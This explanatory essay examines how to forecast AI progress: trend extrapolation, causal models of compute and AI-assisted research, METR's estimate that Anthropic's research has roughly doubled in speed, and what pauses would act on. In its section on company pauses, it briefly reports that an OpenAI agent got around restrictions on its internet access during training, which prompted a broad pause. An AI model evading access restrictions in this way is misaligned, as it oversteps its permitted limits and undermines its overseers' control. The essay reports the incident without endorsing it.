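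Extrapolation therefore worked for a forecaster who picked the right stretch of the past. The longer stretch had more data, but the shorter one came from the period when companies had begun to train reasoning models. The forecaster had to choose between them by judging whether those models would keep improving at the same rate, which is a question about causes. The choice matters more the further ahead she looks. With a doubling every four months, models reach the one-month horizon in August 2027 instead of late 2029.

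Ho and colleagues tested their capability scores by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They had deliberately chosen the hardest starting date, just before reasoning models appeared, and every later record in their data came from a reasoning model. A slight underestimate is a good result in those conditions for a forecast that uses no information about chips or money. The line predicted well because companies kept increasing their spending on the things that caused the scores to rise.

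Trends are less useful for detecting a change quickly. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled its speed, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when it looked for a change of pace in its own index. It estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6, less than three months later.

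Epoch AI chooses between curves by checking how well each one predicts data left out of the fit. This is much better than choosing the curve that looks best, but it tests the curves only under the conditions that produced the past data.

### How the forecasters performed

People who forecast AI by judgement have often underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One surprise proves little, since events with an 8.6% chance do happen, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models later reached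 on several benchmarks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred the other way at first. Early in 2026, the group found that progress in 2025 had been about two thirds as fast as the scenario predicted, on the quantities it could measure. By November, thezvi thought that the speed-up METR had found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments can be true, because the scenario describes a chain of causes in which AI speeds up AI research, and one step can happen earlier than predicted while others happen later.

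Forecasts of that link have been too low as well. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's best estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is now about 2 times, although its plausible range starts at 1.3, so Greenblatt may turn out to have been nearly right. METR's 2025 report did better, calling substantial automation of AI research likely once horizons reached tens of hours. The best models were approaching that level in early 2026.

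Forecasts for a year or two ahead have been more accurate when based on recent trends than on expert judgement. But this was an easy test for trends, because no government or shortage stopped companies from buying more chips and hiring more researchers. Forecasters can't learn from that record what would happen if one did.

### When people respond to a policy

The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why a relationship that has predicted well can fail once a government relies on it. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment both rose. According to Lucas, the relationship had depended on people not expecting the inflation. Once workers expected it, they asked for higher wages, and employers had no reason to hire more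 of them.

Lucas concluded that we can't predict the effects of a new policy from relationships that people's behaviour produced under the old one. We need to know how people make decisions and what they would do under the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Epoch's line for AI capability also depends on expectations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most of the money AI companies spend comes from outside investors rather than customers, so the chips a company buys this year depend on what investors believe about its future models. If governments agreed today to limit training compute from 2028, progress might slow before the limit took effect because investors withdrew money at once, or it might speed up because companies rushed to train their largest models before the deadline. The past points on Epoch's line would not help us predict which would happen.

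Causal models can also fail when conditions change. For example, estimates of how much algorithms improve with extra compute come from years when training runs kept growing. If the size of training runs were limited, researchers might look for different methods, and those estimates might no longer hold. A causal model is better than a trend only if its relationships still hold under the change the modeller wants to predict.

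### If compute grew more slowly

Some changes happen without anyone responding to a policy. Suppose time horizons have been growing eightfold a year, doubling every four months, while compute has been growing fivefold a year. Then chip factories fall behind, and compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year.

An extrapolator who looks only at horizons will still predict a doubling every four months. Another forecaster might think that compute drives some share s of the logarithmic growth in horizons, and that something unaffected by the shortage drives the rest. Her prediction is

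new log growth = ln 8 × [s × (ln 2.5 / ln 5) + (1 − s)]

The fraction ln 2.5 / ln 5 is 0.57, so compute's contribution falls by 43%. The last column of the table shows how long models would take to get from a 12-hour to a one-month horizon.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 8-fold | 4 months | 15 months |
| Compute drives half of log growth | 5.1-fold | 5.1 months | 19 months |
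| Compute drives all of it | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 27 months |

Until the shortage, all three forecasters would have had identical track records, because each of their models gives eightfold growth when compute grows fivefold. Even after the shortage began, it might take a year or more to tell which forecaster was right, because METR's intervals are so wide.

The last row matches the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, which ties horizon growth to a company's total compute for training and experiments. When they add human researchers as a separate input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That corresponds to compute driving about nine tenths of horizon growth, and to a doubling time of 6.5 months in the example.

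Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With those projections, the main model forecasts that AI models will reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI models reach the easier ones before compute growth slows. There is also some sign in the data that each extra multiple of compute adds less than the last one did. If so, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

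These dates assume the older, slower trend. If horizons double every four months from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, they reach one month by about May 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. *METR Time Horizons* lists three possibilities. One is that the fast pace is temporary and slows down in 2026 or 2027, and another is that AI systems match people generally by the end of the decade.

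Recent acceleration is hard to explain with Whitfill and colleagues' model. If progress is proportional to compute, it should speed up only when compute grows faster, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up at Anthropic. A rise in compute for experiments might explain it, since the model includes both kinds. Another possible explanation is that AI models had started to do a useful amount of the research, but Whitfill and colleagues had deliberately left this out.

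### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. If such agents help researchers find better training methods, the next model will be better and will help them more. This is the strongest case for treating AI progress as a cause, because progress seems to produce more progress.

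People call this recursive self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), point out that some people use the term for any feedback from models to their successors, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential or fully autonomous. Cunningham and colleagues ask, more precisely, whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

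Here is a simple version of their model. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and M the amount of research labour that AI models supply. New improvements then arrive at the rate

dA/dt = A^p × M^q

The exponent p describes how existing methods affect the search for new ones. It is low if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The exponent q describes how much AI labour adds. Better methods produce more capable AI workers, so let M = A^r. If we substitute this and divide by A, the growth rate of efficiency is

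(dA/dt)/A = A^(p + qr − 1)

The growth rate of A rises as A rises if p + qr is greater than 1, and falls if it is less than 1. Suppose p is 0.2 and r is 1. If q is 0.5, the sum is 0.7, and the growth rate falls by 19% each time A doubles. If q is 0.9, the sum is 1.1, and the growth rate rises by 7% with each doubling.

AI could do a great deal of the research without causing an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises fast enough, even fully automated research will slow down. Their result contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an explosion would unquestionably follow.

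### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into a fuller version of the model by multiplying three quantities. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, raises the ECI by 6.5 points. The feedback therefore sustains itself if the third quantity, the increase in research effort from each extra ECI point, is at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

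They have almost no direct evidence about that last quantity, but they make a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (ln 4 / 16), well below the threshold.

The real figure is probably lower still. The Decoder reports that the fourfold estimate was the median in a survey of 130 employees, and that Anthropic thinks it a bit high. In spring 2026, Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Another note from METR (2026) explains why. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and other work takes as long as before,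 eight times as much code makes them about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, the figure is 2.3 to 2.7. A 2.8-fold gain over 16 points is only 6.5% per point.

But these are averages over more than a year, while the condition is about the effect of the next point. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive in October as they would have been without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model were less than 4.6 ECI points better than Mythos 5, a doubling would mean a gain of more than 15% per point. According to Infobae, METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because employees answered them with little effort and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

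In September, Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but METR's November report has weakened that argument. Noahpinion replies in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that METR used Anthropic's own index and data that nobody else can see, so readers have to guess how much of the report to believe.

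Even if we accept METR's estimate, a doubling of speed doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining. If a company in the earlier case, where p + qr is 0.7, suddenly ran four times as many AI workers, its growth rate would double at once because q is 0.5. The rate would then decline as the easy discoveries ran out, returning to its old level when A had risen about tenfold. Someone who measured the growth rate soon after the jump would see the same doubling as at the start of a real explosion.

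*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, but picking the rest requires a taller robot. Bottlenecks can also limit how much an agent helps. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce its cost to nothing, the total cost only halves.

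The writer Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about such agents. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics where models have advanced suddenly, because a persistent worker in either field can find many improvements that people have overlooked. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic from making further progress in the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

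### Two measures from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research is automated. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the old work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Most of the acceleration that METR found would then have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

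Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. Whether it has may depend on whether the whole speedup counts or only the part due to AI. METR's central estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and it guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. That is less than double, but the uncertainty in both of METR's numbers is much larger than the difference.

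An outsider worried about the consequences has little reason to care whether the figure is 1.7 or 1.9. But the distinction matters to a company deciding what to restrict, because a rule about how researchers use AI can affect only AI's part of the acceleration.

### Which part of progress does the causing?

In the model, improvements come from the research that AI workers do. The equation includes their ability at AI research and uses the ECI only as a convenient measure of that ability. An AI that became better at biology could have a higher ECI without finding any new training methods.

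Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help with algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. They expect models to improve soonest at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. "AI progress is causing AI progress" would then be true of coding and experiments, but it would be a separate claim that models will improve just as quickly at management or nursing.

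The number of AI workers matters as well as their ability. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI labour as

M = K × e^(γE)

Here K is the compute used to run the models, E is their ECI, and older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. A 100-fold rise in K then adds as much labour as a rise of 15 to 31 ECI points, which is one to two years of progress at Epoch's rate. Running many more copies probably brings diminishing returns, which this formula omits. OpenAI's managers would also have had little reason to run so many copies of a worse model. Still, much of the recent growth in AI labour may have come from the managers' decision to run more copies.

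The best evidence that AI progress causes more progress is evidence that particular models, such as those Anthropic trained between July and October, help people build the next ones. The upward trend in models' scores will continue only if people keep choosing research problems for the models and giving them chips, or hand these jobs over to the models.

In a slower loop, better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips to train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating inside individual companies, even though AI has had little measurable effect on national output.

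### What a slowdown would act on

In July 2026 about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI progress. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described the letter in his newsletter. On 12 September Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic has also argued that the world should have the option of a pause.

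Nobody can change the pace of AI progress directly, just as nobody can set the ECI. A company or government has to limit something more specific, and what it limits determines what can continue.

| What people limit | What it changes directly | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the largest training runs | Better methods and AI's help with research |
| AI's use in research | The amount of AI labour | Growth in chips and human staff |
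| Particular training runs | When the next models are ready | Experiments and other runs |
| Releases | Who can use a model, and the company's revenue | Use inside the company |

If feedback through AI research is strong, a limit on training compute will slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, because better methods can partly replace compute. If experiments and large training runs are the bottleneck, the same limit will slow progress a lot, and a limit on AI's use in research will slow it less. Delaying releases could speed up research for a while, because chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead.

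The companies' own pauses in 2026 were mostly of the third kind. In August OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools.

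The September pause was the broadest, because it also covered much of the work those models could do for OpenAI's researchers. The August pauses gave staff time to fix safeguards, but they would hardly show in a capability index. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without any progress would mean about half a point less growth. Epoch's interval for a record model extends about 3 points either way, so progress would have to stop completely for about eleven weeks to make a difference that large.

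Amodei's call has had no visible effect on Anthropic's pace so far. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. METR was working at Anthropic when the essay appeared, and its finding that the company had doubled its speed made the call look inconsistent. But it is too early to use the report as evidence that pacing doesn't work, because METR's estimate covers the year from October 2025 and Anthropic had finished training at least one of the new models before Amodei wrote the essay.

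Anthropic's main commitment so far, to let outside evaluators work inside the company, gives other people better information about its pace but doesn't reduce it. Its redactions could plausibly do more to slow rivals. Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets and make METR's conclusions harder to check.

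After METR's report, several forecasters moved up their dates for AI that can do all AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and adds that the dates will be later if companies or governments limit the pace. Readers therefore need to know whether a forecast assumes that nobody will act on it. If a government uses a forecast to justify a pause and the pause works, the forecast should turn out wrong.

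It will also be hard to tell whether a pause has worked. If Anthropic's progress fell back to its old rate in 2027, supporters of pacing could claim the credit, but the index would look the same if the company's agents had run out of easy improvements. To tell which had happened, an evaluator inside the company would need monthly records of how much compute, staff time and AI labour went into research, and how many improvements resulted.
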